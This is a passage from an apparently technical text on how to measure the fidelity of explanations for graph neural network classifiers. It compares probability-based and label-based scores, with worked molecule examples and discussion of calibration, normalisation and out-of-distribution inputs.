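In all four cases the GNN loses the same amount of evidence, but the change in probability is about 50 times as large in the first as in the last. When a model is very confident, explanations therefore tend to look both sufficient and unnecessary, because the probability barely drops whether the explanation is kept alone or deleted. Saturation can affect the explainer too. Yuan and colleagues warn that gradient-based explainers, which measure how much the output responds to tiny changes in the input, can hardly detect what matters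 where the output is nearly flat.

An evaluator can average the change in log-odds instead, but this can exaggerate changes that have no practical importance. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.99 lowers the log-odds by 4.6, twice as much as a fall from 0.90 to 0.47, although only the second flips the label. A few extreme graphs can also dominate the average. Adding the same number to every raw logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a change in one logit may mean nothing. The log-odds or the difference between two logits is a better measure.

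Probability is still the more useful scale for most purposes, since people see and act on probabilities. Log-odds are helpful as a second measure if most of the model's probabilities are above about 0.99, because the explainers' ordinary scores may then be too close together to tell apart.

### Confidence and temperature

If a model's probabilities are always close to 0 or 1, probability fidelity is almost the same as counting label flips, so it adds little information beyond accuracy fidelity. The probability of the predicted class starts near 1. After the input changes, it either stays near 1, which adds almost nothing to the score, or drops to near 0, which flips the label and adds almost 1.

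A model's confidence can also change without changing its labels. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the class with the highest probability stays the same.

The next table rescales the three probabilities of "toxic" for the molecule from the first section. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged.

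| Temperature | Whole molecule | Explanation alone | Without explanation | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The label is "toxic" in all twelve cases, so the label versions of both scores are 0 at every temperature. The probability versions change a lot, but not in a consistent direction. Fidelity+ rises as the temperature falls from 2 to 0.5, then drops as the probabilities saturate.

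Rescaling is guaranteed to preserve labels only if the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. If a laboratory calls a molecule toxic above a threshold of 0.3, a temperature of 2 raises a probability of 0.25 to 0.37 and changes the label to toxic. Some other ways of adjusting confidence can change which class has the highest probability. Platt scaling, for example, adds a constant as well as rescaling, which can move a probability across 0.5.

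People usually apply these methods to improve calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.80 are correct. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) tested how calibration affects explanations of image classifiers. In one of the models they tested, temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.20 to 0.04.

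Scafarto and colleagues then blurred the pixels of each image in the order of importance given by the explanation, and tracked the probability of the predicted class. An overconfident model starts from a higher probability, so they divided each curve by its starting value. With two explainers that use only the model's outputs, Meaningful Perturbation and RISE, the probability fell faster on the calibrated models, which they interpret as a sign of better explanations. When they removed image regions in random order, the curves were similar before and after calibration, so the division seems to have worked reasonably well on average. But dividing by the starting value doesn't remove the effect of temperature in every case. For the molecule above, dividing Fidelity+ by the starting probability gives 0.39 at a temperature of 1 and 0.30 at a temperature of 2.

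An evaluator can check how much a result depends on the model's confidence without running the model again. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), a study of language models that answer yes-or-no questions about causes, did this for calibration by saving the logits and rescaling them at different temperatures. The same method works for fidelity if the evaluator saves the logits for both the original and altered inputs. If two explainers swap ranks at a slightly different temperature, the difference between them isn't robust.

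Calibrating two models before comparing their explanations is sensible, but it doesn't put them on the same scale. A calibrated model that is right 95% of the time should be more confident than one that is right 60% of the time, so its probabilities will be closer to 0 or 1.

### Normalising for the model

Carton and colleagues propose dividing by how far the probability could plausibly fall. They run the model on an empty input and define the "null difference" as

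$$\text{NullDiff} = \max\left(0,\; p^{\text{whole}} - p^{\text{empty}}\right)$$

This depends on the balance of classes in the data, the model's default prediction and its calibration. After treating any rise in probability as 0, their normalised scores amount to

$$\text{Normalised necessity} = \frac{p^{\text{whole}} - p^{\text{deleted}}}{\text{NullDiff}} \qquad \text{Normalised sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{p^{\text{whole}} - p^{\text{kept}}}{\text{NullDiff}}$$

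They limit both to between 0 and 1, and higher is better for both.

Suppose the GNN gives "toxic" a probability of 0.40 for an empty graph. For the same molecule as before, the null difference is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, so the normalised necessity is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70 and the normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.28/0.50 = 0.44. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the ordinary Fidelity+ from 0.35 to 0.22, but the normalised version only changes from 0.70 to 0.75. At a temperature of 0.1, however, the normalised version falls to 0.12. Normalising helps with moderate differences in confidence but can't recover information lost when probabilities saturate.

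Carton and colleagues tested the method on words that people had highlighted as the reasons for a label. The highlighted words were the same for every classifier, so any difference in score came from the classifiers. RoBERTa, a neural language model, was generally the most accurate classifier they tested. On five of six datasets, the words looked less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are simpler.

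Normalising corrected a misleading result on a dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. People had highlighted almost nothing in the harmless comments, yet these nearly empty explanations scored as highly sufficient because RoBERTa predicted "no attack" by default. After normalisation, they were barely better than an empty input. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, explanations for one class had seemed more necessary than those for the other, but normalising largely removed the difference. Similar differences remained on two other datasets, so the model's default prediction couldn't explain them.

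The scores also kept fluctuating during training after RoBERTa's accuracy had settled, so two equally accurate versions of a model can give different fidelity scores for the same explanations.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses the same normalisation to make comparisons between models and tasks fairer. The normalisation works poorly when the null difference is small. If the GNN gave an empty graph a probability of 0.85 for "toxic", the null difference would be only 0.05, and the molecule's explanation would have a normalised necessity of 1 and a normalised sufficiency of 0. If the null difference is 0, the scores are undefined. An empty graph is also off-distribution, so its probability may be a poor baseline.

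Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, look for the limits of the score directly. They remove the words of a text one at a time, in the explainer's order of importance, and average the fall in the model's output over all the steps. Then they search for the orders that give the highest and lowest possible averages, and use these to rescale the score:

$$\text{Normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

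An example shows why rescaling is necessary. One model adds up four inputs with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another uses weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. All the inputs are 1, and each explanation lists the weights exactly. Removing the inputs one after another, from most to least important, leaves the output an average of 0.75 below its original value for the first model and 0.90 below for the second. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because its model relies on fewer inputs. After rescaling, both score 1.

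The limits also varied widely among real language models. On the same set of short reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues suspect that counting how many words must be deleted before the label flips has a similar problem, because the label flips after fewer deletions when a model relies on few words.

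Rescaling often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the order of the explainers for a given model. Across five datasets, the correlation between the explainer rankings before and after rescaling was between 0.81 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. For the model rankings, the correlation was as low as 0.25. We would expect the explainer rankings to be more stable, because rescaling can't change the order of two explainers on a single text and only changes their averages by giving some texts more weight than others.

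Edin and colleagues therefore consider rescaling unnecessary for ranking explainers on one model, but essential for comparing models or judging whether a single score is high. Rescaling also takes much more computation. Trying every order is practical only for very short texts, and their faster approximate search still took about a minute for a text of 100 words or word fragments and ten minutes for one of 512. The empty input is always the same, so the null difference needs only one extra run of the model per dataset, which makes it a more practical first check.

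## When the two measures rank explanations differently

One explanation may score better on accuracy fidelity and another on probability fidelity, even when both scores come from the same runs of the same model. A label flips only when the probabilities shift enough to make another class the most likely. A small shift is enough on a borderline graph, while a much larger one may not be enough on a graph that the model classifies confidently.

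### How far a probability can move before the label flips

Suppose a GNN has two classes and a threshold of 0.5. Let $p$ be the probability of the predicted class for the whole graph, and $p'$ the probability of the same class after the evaluator alters the graph. The margin is $p - 0.5$. The label flips when $p'$ is below 0.5, which we can rewrite as

$$p - p' > p - 0.5$$

The left side is the fall in probability and the right side is the margin, so the label flips exactly when the fall exceeds the margin. If $p'$ is exactly 0.5, the label depends on how the software breaks ties. With a threshold other than 0.5, the margin is the distance between the probability and that threshold.

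A chart with one point per graph can show both measures, with the graph's margin on the horizontal axis and its fall in probability on the vertical axis. A graph's label flips if its point is above the diagonal where the two are equal. Accuracy fidelity is the share of points above that diagonal, and probability fidelity is the average height of all the points. The same chart works for a surrogate that uses the classifier's threshold, with the surrogate's own probability as $p'$.

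With more than two classes, what matters is the gap between the two highest probabilities, $g = P_1 - P_2$. Suppose the evaluator alters the graph and another class, $c$, overtakes the predicted class. The predicted class was ahead of $c$ by at least $g$ and now has no lead, so its fall and the rise of $c$ must add up to at least $g$:

$$(P_1 - Q_1) + (Q_c - P_c) \geq g$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after the change. Total variation distance includes half of each absolute change, so it must be at least half of the left side. A flip therefore requires

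$$TV(P,Q) \geq \frac{g}{2}$$

With two classes, half the gap is $(p - (1-p))/2 = p - 0.5$, which is the margin again.

A change of this size is necessary for a flip but not sufficient. In the earlier three-class example, the total variation distance was 0.25, well above half the gap (0.15), but the label stayed "toxic" because probability moved only between the other two classes.

The reverse can happen if the evaluator tracks only the predicted class. Suppose the probabilities of "toxic", "irritant" and "safe" go from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to 0.42, 0.50 and 0.08. The label changes to "irritant" even though "toxic" became more probable. The signed one-class version of Fidelity− would be −0.02 for this graph, which is better than the score of 0 for a perfect reproduction. This can only happen when the predicted class starts with less than half the probability, because a class with more than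 half is always the predicted one. It may be quite common for a model like the inaccurate five-class sentiment classifier mentioned earlier.

We can also use the margin to work out how many labels could have flipped when we only know the average change in probability. Suppose there are two classes and every graph has a margin of at least $m$. Each flip then adds at least $m$ to the total absolute change, and the other graphs can't subtract anything, so

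$$\text{flip rate} \leq \frac{\text{mean absolute change}}{m}$$

If a GNN gives its predicted class a probability of at least 0.90 on every molecule, $m$ is 0.40. A mean absolute change of 0.05 then means that at most 0.05/0.40 = 12.5% of the labels flipped. With more than two classes, the bound is the mean total variation distance divided by half the smallest gap between the top two class probabilities.

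One borderline graph is enough to make this limit useless, because $m$ is the smallest margin in the test set. A more practical version lets us choose any $m$ and treats all the graphs with smaller margins as if they had flipped:

$$\text{flip rate} \leq \text{share of margins below } m + \frac{\text{mean absolute change}}{m}$$

For example, if 5% of the molecules have a margin below 0.20 and the mean absolute change is 0.02, at most 0.05 + 0.10 = 15% of the labels flipped. A reader can try several values of $m$ and keep the lowest bound. The bound only holds for absolute changes, because signed ones can cancel.

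We can infer much less about the probabilities from a low flip rate. If no labels flipped, no probability fell by more than its margin, but a confident model's margins average nearly 0.5, so the mean fall could be anything up to that amount.

### Four graphs and two explanations

Suppose a two-class GNN predicts "toxic" for four molecules. The table shows the probability it assigns to "toxic" for each whole molecule and for the explanations from explainers A and B.

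| Molecule | Whole molecule | Margin | A's explanation alone | B's explanation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| **Fidelity−, labels** | | | **0** | **0.50** |
| **Fidelity−, probabilities** | | | **0.2175** | **0.05** |

Lower is better for both scores. A matches the classifier's label for every molecule and B for only half of them, but B's probabilities are more than four times as close to the classifier's.

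A's largest falls, 0.40 and 0.38, are on the molecules with the widest margins. Its mean fall of 0.2175 is close to the most that any explainer could cause without flipping a label, because the four margins average 0.25. B reproduces the two confident predictions to within 0.01. Its falls on molecules 3 and 4 are only 0.12 and 0.06, but they exceed the margins of 0.10 and 0.05, so both labels flip.

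If the same probabilities came from inputs with the explanations deleted, they would give Fidelity+, for which higher is better. B would then be the better explainer by accuracy fidelity, and A by probability fidelity.

The two measures can disagree even when the margins are all equal. Suppose a GNN gives its predicted class a probability of 0.80 on each of ten graphs. One explainer lowers all ten probabilities by 0.25, which flips no labels. Another lowers two of them by 0.35 and reproduces the other eight exactly, which flips two labels but gives a mean fall of only 0.07. The first ranks higher on accuracy fidelity because its errors all stay within the margins, while the second ranks higher on probability fidelity because its two large errors are averaged with eight exact matches.

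With two classes and signed changes, the two measures can't rank two explanations of a single graph in opposite orders. If method A's explanation preserves the predicted label and method B's flips it, the probability of the originally predicted class is at least 0.5 under A and below 0.5 under B, so it falls further under B. Two explanations can tie on accuracy fidelity and still differ on probability fidelity, but the measures can rank the methods in opposite orders only when averaged over several graphs.

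That guarantee doesn't hold for absolute changes. A rise in probability from 0.60 to 0.95 is larger than a fall from 0.60 to 0.49, but only the fall changes the predicted label. The guarantee also fails with three or more classes if the evaluator tracks only one class, as in the example where the probability of "toxic" rose to 0.42 but stayed below that of "irritant".

### A reversal in published results

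*ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) computed Fidelity+ and Fidelity− on both labels and probabilities for several explainers. One of its datasets is Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. The GNN assigns each paper one of seven topics, so each prediction is about one node instead of a whole graph.

Their own explainer, Zorro, builds an explanation by adding nodes and features one at a time. At each step, it replaces all unselected features with random values from the dataset and measures how often the GNN still predicts the same topic. It stops when this rate reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.85 or 0.98.

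They compared Zorro with explainers that produce soft masks, which they converted to hard masks by keeping the top 50% or 30% of the entries. Grad is a simple gradient-based explainer, and GNNExplainer learns a mask that preserves as much information about the prediction as possible. These are the results for a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of GNN.

| Explanation | Features kept | Nodes kept | Fidelity−, labels | Fidelity−, probabilities |
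|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro, threshold 0.85 | 7 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Zorro, threshold 0.98 | 15 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Grad, top 50% | 710 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Grad, top 30% | 430 | 6 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| GNNExplainer, top 50% | 710 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The sizes are approximate because Funke and colleagues report each mask's entropy, which for a hard mask is the natural logarithm of the number of parts it keeps.

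Zorro at a threshold of 0.85 does better than the top half of Grad's mask on labels (0.00 against 0.04, where lower is better) but worse on probabilities (0.18 against 0.04). The other three explanations in the table rank in the same order on both measures. Zorro's rank probably changes because its stopping rule uses only labels. The algorithm stops once the predicted topic stays the same often enough, regardless of how far its probability has fallen. With seven topics, the predicted topic can lose a lot of probability and still be the most likely.

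This doesn't mean that Grad's explanations are better. They contain about 100 times as many features as Zorro's, and it is much easier to reproduce a prediction when the explanation keeps half of the input. Few people could make sense of an explanation with 700 features. Funke and colleagues consider Zorro the clear winner after accounting for size, even on probabilities. That seems reasonable given such a large difference, but we can't tell from the table how Grad would do with seven features.

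The results also show that label-based fidelity can give different explanations the same score. When Funke and colleagues raised Zorro's threshold from 0.80 to 0.96, the number of features roughly doubled, from 6 to 13, but the label version of Fidelity− stayed at 0.00. The probability version improved with larger explanations, from 0.18 at a threshold of 0.85 to 0.08 at 0.98.

On Cora, the reversal between Zorro at 0.85 and the top half of Grad's mask also occurred with two of the three types of GNN tested besides the GCN. With the third, GIN, Grad was better on both measures.

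Rankings can also reverse under Fidelity+, where higher scores are better. GradInput, a variant of Grad that multiplies each gradient by the input's value, scored 0.16 on labels and 0.31 on probabilities when the evaluators deleted the top 30% of its mask. Zorro at 0.85 scored 0.31 on labels and 0.26 on probabilities, so it was ahead of GradInput on labels but behind it on probabilities.

The ranking of Grad and Zorro also depends on how the evaluator fills in the unselected features, even when only labels are compared. The scores in the table come from setting those features to zero. When Funke and colleagues used random values instead, the top half of Grad's mask preserved the label 89% of the time, and Zorro at 0.85 preserved it 87% of the time.

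In other studies the two versions agree. Christiansen and colleagues usually found similar behaviour on labels and probabilities. Zheng and colleagues proposed a modified fidelity score that deletes random subsets of edges instead of all of them at once. A label-based version of their score consistently improved on the ordinary label version on one molecular and three synthetic datasets, so their conclusion didn't depend on using probabilities. Reversals are possible, but there is too little evidence to say how common they are.

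### Rank non-equivalence

Shanklin and colleagues give a general definition of this kind of disagreement. Two criteria $F$ and $F'$ are "rank-non-equivalent" if there is some model score, some input and some pair of explanations $e$ and $e'$ of the same output for which

$$e \succ_F e' \quad \text{and} \quad e' \succ_{F'} e$$

where $e \succ_F e'$ means that $e$ scores as more faithful than $e'$ on criterion $F$. Both preferences must be strict, so a tie on one criterion isn't enough. A single case is sufficient, however, so two criteria can be rank-non-equivalent even if they almost always agree.

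The definition applies to explanations of a single input. With two classes, the label version of Fidelity− and the signed probability version don't meet it, because they can't favour opposite explanations of the same graph. If we extend the definition to averages over a test set, the four molecules are enough to show that the two versions do meet it.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that three existing criteria disagree in this way. Two of them are sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the text-classification names for Fidelity− and Fidelity+. They construct a model with four yes-or-no inputs, which gives the predicted class a probability of 1 when all four are present. The table shows how that probability changes for two of their explanations.

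| Explanation | Kept alone | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Inputs 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Inputs 2 and 3 are slightly more sufficient, since keeping only them leaves a higher probability. Inputs 3 and 4 are more necessary, since deleting them reduces the probability to almost zero. Both tests use probabilities, so an evaluator who prefers probabilities to labels still has to choose between the two tests. With labels assigned at a threshold of 0.5, the classifier no longer predicts the original class for any of the four altered inputs, and the explanations tie on both tests.

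Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise because the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. We can only check whether an explanation is accurate if we know what it means, and a list of atoms could mean either that the atoms are enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on them. The list could also explain either the label (why the GNN classified the molecule as toxic) or the probability (why it gave "toxic" a probability of 0.90 and not 0.60).

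On this view, testing cannot show which criterion is correct in general. An evaluator has to justify the choice by what people will use the explanation for. Shanklin and colleagues sort the possible reasons into three kinds: explanatory (what the explanation is about), institutional (what the rules require it to disclose) and normative (what purpose the disclosure serves).

Shanklin and colleagues describe each criterion by the altered inputs it compares, how it assesses the model's response to each, and how it combines the results. Accuracy fidelity and probability fidelity can use the same altered inputs and the same average, and then differ only in whether they assess labels or probabilities. In their case study, Shanklin and colleagues examine the choice of altered inputs and leave the assessment for future work, so they don't say whether labels or probabilities are better.

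*BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph models, argues that no single measure of faithfulness works for all kinds of datasets and explanations, and chooses between two measures accordingly. Azzolin and colleagues show that different faithfulness metrics can rank explainers differently. They conclude that readers cannot interpret a score without knowing the metric's settings, including how it measures the change in the model's output. They also warn that a company explaining its loan decisions could choose settings that make its explanations look faithful, and not disclose them. Similarly, anyone who computes fidelity on both labels and probabilities could publish only the better result. Choosing the main measure before seeing the scores, and reporting both, would prevent this.

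A different approach is to test the metrics themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes "diagnosticity", the probability that a metric ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

where $u$ really is more faithful than $v$. In practice, the comparison is between explanations that should be faithful and random ones.

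On single graphs with two classes, signed probabilities never have lower diagnosticity than labels. Whenever the labels separate two explanations, the probabilities separate them in the same direction. The probabilities also separate many pairs on which the labels tie, and this definition of diagnosticity counts a tie as a failure. These extra comparisons can be wrong, but diagnosticity doesn't penalise a wrong answer more than a tie.

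Shanklin and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a metric can reliably measure the wrong thing. High diagnosticity would show that probabilities are good for distinguishing faithful explanations from random ones, but not that a user who sees only the label should care when the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55.

### Which measure suits which use

If a laboratory discards every molecule that its GNN labels "toxic", and nobody looks at the probability, accuracy fidelity at the laboratory's own threshold is the natural choice. In the four-molecule example, A's explanations lead to the same decisions as the GNN's original predictions, even though the probabilities fall. B's explanations would lead the laboratory to keep two molecules that it would otherwise have discarded.

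The case study by Shanklin and colleagues concerns a decision of this kind. US lenders must give applicants the principal reasons for refusing them credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It divides the difference in the model's score, measured in log-odds of default, among the applicant's characteristics and reports those with the largest shares as the reasons.

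Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice that gives two reasons lists late payments and recent credit applications.

Suppose this applicant's log-odds are 3.5 above the cut-off for approval. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4 and change the decision, but correcting only one of the problems named in the notice would not. If we test one characteristic at a time and check whether the decision changes, we find the two that the notice leaves out. This could matter a lot to an applicant whose credit use the lender had recorded wrongly.

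Checking whether the decision changes can also miss important reasons. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if a penalty applies when either of two characteristics is bad, correcting only one when both are bad changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. Using probabilities wouldn't help, because the score would also stay the same. The evaluator would have to change both characteristics together.

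**A score used for ranking.** Suppose instead that the laboratory can test only the two molecules with the highest predicted probability of being toxic. The threshold no longer matters, so accuracy fidelity is of little use. Based on the predictions for the whole molecules, the laboratory would choose molecules 1 and 2. B's explanations lead to the same choice, but A's rank molecule 3 above molecule 2.

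Probability fidelity is the better of the two measures here, but it doesn't measure ranking directly. If an explainer lowered every probability by 0.2, the average fall would be large but the order would be unchanged. For a surrogate or a set of subgraph explanations, a better measure to report is how often two graphs stay in the same order. Of the six pairs among the four molecules, B keeps the order of five, while A keeps four, reverses one and produces one tie.

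**A threshold that may move.** With two classes, there is a simple relationship between the two measures when the threshold is unknown. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance that it lies between $p$ and $p'$ and flips the label is $|p - p'|$. Averaging over the graphs gives

$$\text{mean absolute change} = \text{average flip rate over all thresholds}$$

The absolute version of probability fidelity therefore equals accuracy fidelity averaged over every possible threshold. This average is 0.2175 for A and 0.05 for B, even though A is better at a threshold of 0.5.

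A's advantage on labels reverses when the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.58. At 0.58, the GNN labels molecule 4 "non-toxic" both before and after the input is changed, so its label no longer flips with either explanation. A now flips the labels of the other three molecules, while B flips only the label of molecule 3, so the label version of Fidelity− becomes 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

Few laboratories would consider every threshold from 0 to 1, so averaging the flip rate over a realistic range makes more sense. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.275 for A and 0.225 for B, a much smaller difference than over the full range. The evaluator can compute these averages from saved probabilities without rerunning the model.

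**Debugging.** A developer who wants to know what a model relies on needs to see changes in probability even when they don't flip the label. Suppose deleting an irrelevant chlorine atom lowers the probability of "toxic" from 0.97 to 0.70. The label version of Fidelity+ is 0 for this molecule, so the atom looks harmless, but the same drop could flip the label of a molecule that the GNN classifies less confidently. The signed change in probability is more useful because it shows how much the model relies on the atom and whether the atom raises or lowers the probability.

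Label changes still help a developer decide which graphs to inspect first. If deleting the chlorine atom flips the label of a molecule that the GNN wrongly classified as toxic, the developer has found a probable cause of the mistake. For this kind of debugging, a list of individual graphs with their prediction changes and margins is more helpful than the average of either measure.

### Sensitivity against suitability

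Yuan and colleagues favour probabilities for their sensitivity, whereas Amara and colleagues prefer labels for classification. Both positions have merit, but neither holds for every use.

Probability fidelity's sensitivity is an advantage on a small test set. Suppose explainer A lowers every probability by 0.10 and explainer B lowers every probability by 0.15. The difference is obvious from the probabilities, but the labels differ only on graphs with a margin between 0.10 and 0.15, which might be 5 graphs out of 100. All five would favour A, but two equally good explainers would produce a five-to-none split in one direction or the other about 6% of the time. Accuracy fidelity would therefore need more graphs to establish the difference.

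But a more sensitive measure also responds to differences that may not matter to the user. It can rank B's explanations of the four molecules far above A's because of changes that would never affect a fixed decision. It is also sensitive to the model's calibration.

Amara and colleagues recommend the label version for classification and the probability version for regression, because the probability version uses only predicted probabilities while the label version uses an indicator function. This difference between the formulas is a weak reason to prefer labels for classification, since most classifiers output probabilities too. Regression models, on the other hand, have no class probabilities to compare.

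Their experiments also depart from the recommendation. All six of their datasets are classification tasks, yet in the main part of the paper they measure faithfulness with the probability version. They use this score to rank explainers and show that the rankings differ between datasets. The label version and the recommendation both appear in an appendix.

Their preference makes sense when people use only the label. The threshold is then part of the system being explained, and a measure that ignores it measures something else. When researchers compare explainers on a benchmark, usually no decision depends on the label, and 0.5 is just the software's default threshold. Probability fidelity is then the better main measure, because the ranking doesn't depend on an arbitrary threshold and the test set can be smaller.

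Both scores come from the same model outputs, so there is little reason to publish only one. If they rank explanations differently, the reason usually lies in the margins of the graphs whose labels flipped. For the four molecules, a report would only need to add that both of B's flips were on predictions with margins of 0.10 or less.

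## How altering the input distorts both measures

Both measures rest on the assumption that a prediction changes because of the information the evaluator removed. But it may change instead because the altered graph is unlike any graph the GNN was trained on. This effect distorts both labels and probabilities, though in different ways.

### Why a cut-down graph is a strange input

A GNN trained to classify graphs like those in its training data may be inaccurate on other graphs. Cutting a graph down to its explanation usually makes it very different from the training graphs. In MUTAG, for example, one accepted explanation for a mutagenic molecule is an NO<sub>2</sub> group, which has three atoms, while the molecules have about 30 on average. Deleting the explanation tends to change the graph less, but it can leave gaps or disconnected pieces that no training molecule has.

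Zheng and colleagues checked this on BA-2motifs, a synthetic dataset of random graphs, each with a small pattern attached, either a "house" or a five-node cycle. The pattern determines the class, so it serves as the correct explanation. They trained a network to compress each graph to two numbers and plotted the results. The explanations and the leftover graphs both lay clearly apart from the whole graphs. Amara and colleagues looked at the internal representations of a GNN trained on MUTAG and found that fragments of toxic molecules lay closer to whole non-toxic molecules. This would explain why their GNN predicted "non-toxic" for valid toxic fragments.

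Fidelity scores can be misleading even when the classifier is perfect. In an example simplified from Zheng and colleagues, a GNN predicts "toxic" only if a molecule has a nitro group and at least ten bonds. Every molecule in the data has at least ten bonds, so the second condition never affects predictions on the original molecules. If the evaluator keeps only the nitro group, the GNN predicts "non-toxic", and the explanation gets the worst possible Fidelity− on labels.

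That score is literally correct, because the nitro group alone isn't enough for this GNN to predict toxicity. But users want to know why the GNN calls one real molecule toxic and another harmless, and the number of bonds doesn't explain that difference.

### What the distortion does to each measure

Suppose a GNN gives four molecules "toxic" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, and the explanations contain everything that matters. Fidelity− should then be 0. The table shows the scores if all four probabilities drop by the same amount because the fragments look unusual to the GNN.

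| Spurious fall in probability | Fidelity−, probabilities | Fidelity−, labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Probability fidelity registers every spurious shift at its actual size. Accuracy fidelity does not register the smallest shift, but it overstates the larger ones once they exceed the molecules' margins and change the predicted labels. Accuracy fidelity is therefore safer only if the distortion is small and the model is confident.

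If altering the input caused the same spurious fall in predicted probability for every graph and every explainer, probability fidelity computed from signed differences would still rank the explainers correctly, because all their scores would rise equally. Accuracy fidelity might not, because the fall would change more predicted labels for an explainer that leaves many graphs just above the threshold. In practice, the distortion probably depends on the size and shape of the explanation. An explainer that returns scattered bonds creates stranger inputs than one that returns a large connected piece, which can bias the ranking on either measure.

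A spurious fall caused by altering the input makes an explanation look less sufficient when the evaluator keeps it, but more necessary when the evaluator deletes it. A spurious rise is also possible and has the opposite effects.

### Correct, inverted and random explanations

Amara and colleagues compared explainers with three artificial baselines. "Truth" gives full weight to the edges in the ground-truth explanation, "Inverse" reverses those weights, and "Random" assigns weights at random. They scored each with their own probability version of Fidelity−, where higher scores are better.

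Truth scored only about 0.5 on four of the five datasets with a ground truth. The exception was Benzene, where the task is to detect benzene rings. Inverse ranked best by a wide margin on MNISTbin, a set of graphs made from images of handwritten zeros and ones, and Random ranked best on BA-2Motifs.

We would expect a score of 0.5 if the GNN confidently predicted the same class for every fragment. BA-2Motifs has equal numbers of graphs in its two classes, so half the probabilities would stay near 1 and the other half would drop to near 0. Amara and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether the model mispredicted because the inputs were strange or because it never relied on the human explanation. The first seems more likely on BA-2Motifs, since the GNN labelled about 99% of the test graphs correctly and the attached pattern distinguishes the classes.

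The results for Inverse and Random are weaker evidence about strange inputs, because size may explain them. Amara and colleagues used the baselines' full masks but kept only the top ten edges from each explainer. The ground truth covers about 24% of the edges in MNISTbin, so Inverse keeps about 76% of the graph. A random mask gives almost every edge some weight, so it leaves out almost nothing. The GNN for MNISTbin also seems to depend little on edges, because each node carries the position and brightness of a patch of the image. (The section "Comparing explainers of graph classifiers" deals with matching explanations by size.)

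The explainers' rankings also changed with the method of removal. "Hard" removal deletes edges from the graph, while "soft" removal keeps them but sets their weights to zero. A soft mask, by contrast, gives edges intermediate weights. The top three explainers differed between hard and soft removal on every dataset except Benzene.

Setting an edge's weight to zero doesn't necessarily stop information from passing along it. In the variant of GIN that Amara and colleagues used, a node's message to its neighbour is its own feature vector plus a term computed from the edge weight, so the feature vector still gets through when the weight is zero. Their graph attention network similarly adds the edge's contribution to an attention score that already depends on the nodes. Because soft removal leaves some of the information in, it makes the input less strange, but explanations may also look more sufficient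 and less necessary than they are. Hard removal does cut the connection, but it lowers the scores of explainers whose output falls into disconnected pieces.

An evaluator should check how the GNN uses edge weights before relying on soft removal. The replacement value also matters for features. In the Zorro experiments, using random values instead of zeros changed the ranking of two explainers when fidelity was measured by predicted labels.

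### Fine-tuning the model on reduced graphs

Amara and colleagues propose to make the altered graphs familiar to the model. Their procedure, GInX-Eval, ranks the edges of every graph by the explainer's weights and removes the top 10% from both the training and test graphs. It then fine-tunes the GNN on the reduced training graphs, which means training it further from its existing state, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. The evaluator repeats this for larger shares of edges, up to 90%. If $t$ is the share removed,

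$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{test accuracy}(t)$$

A higher score means that the removed edges were more informative.

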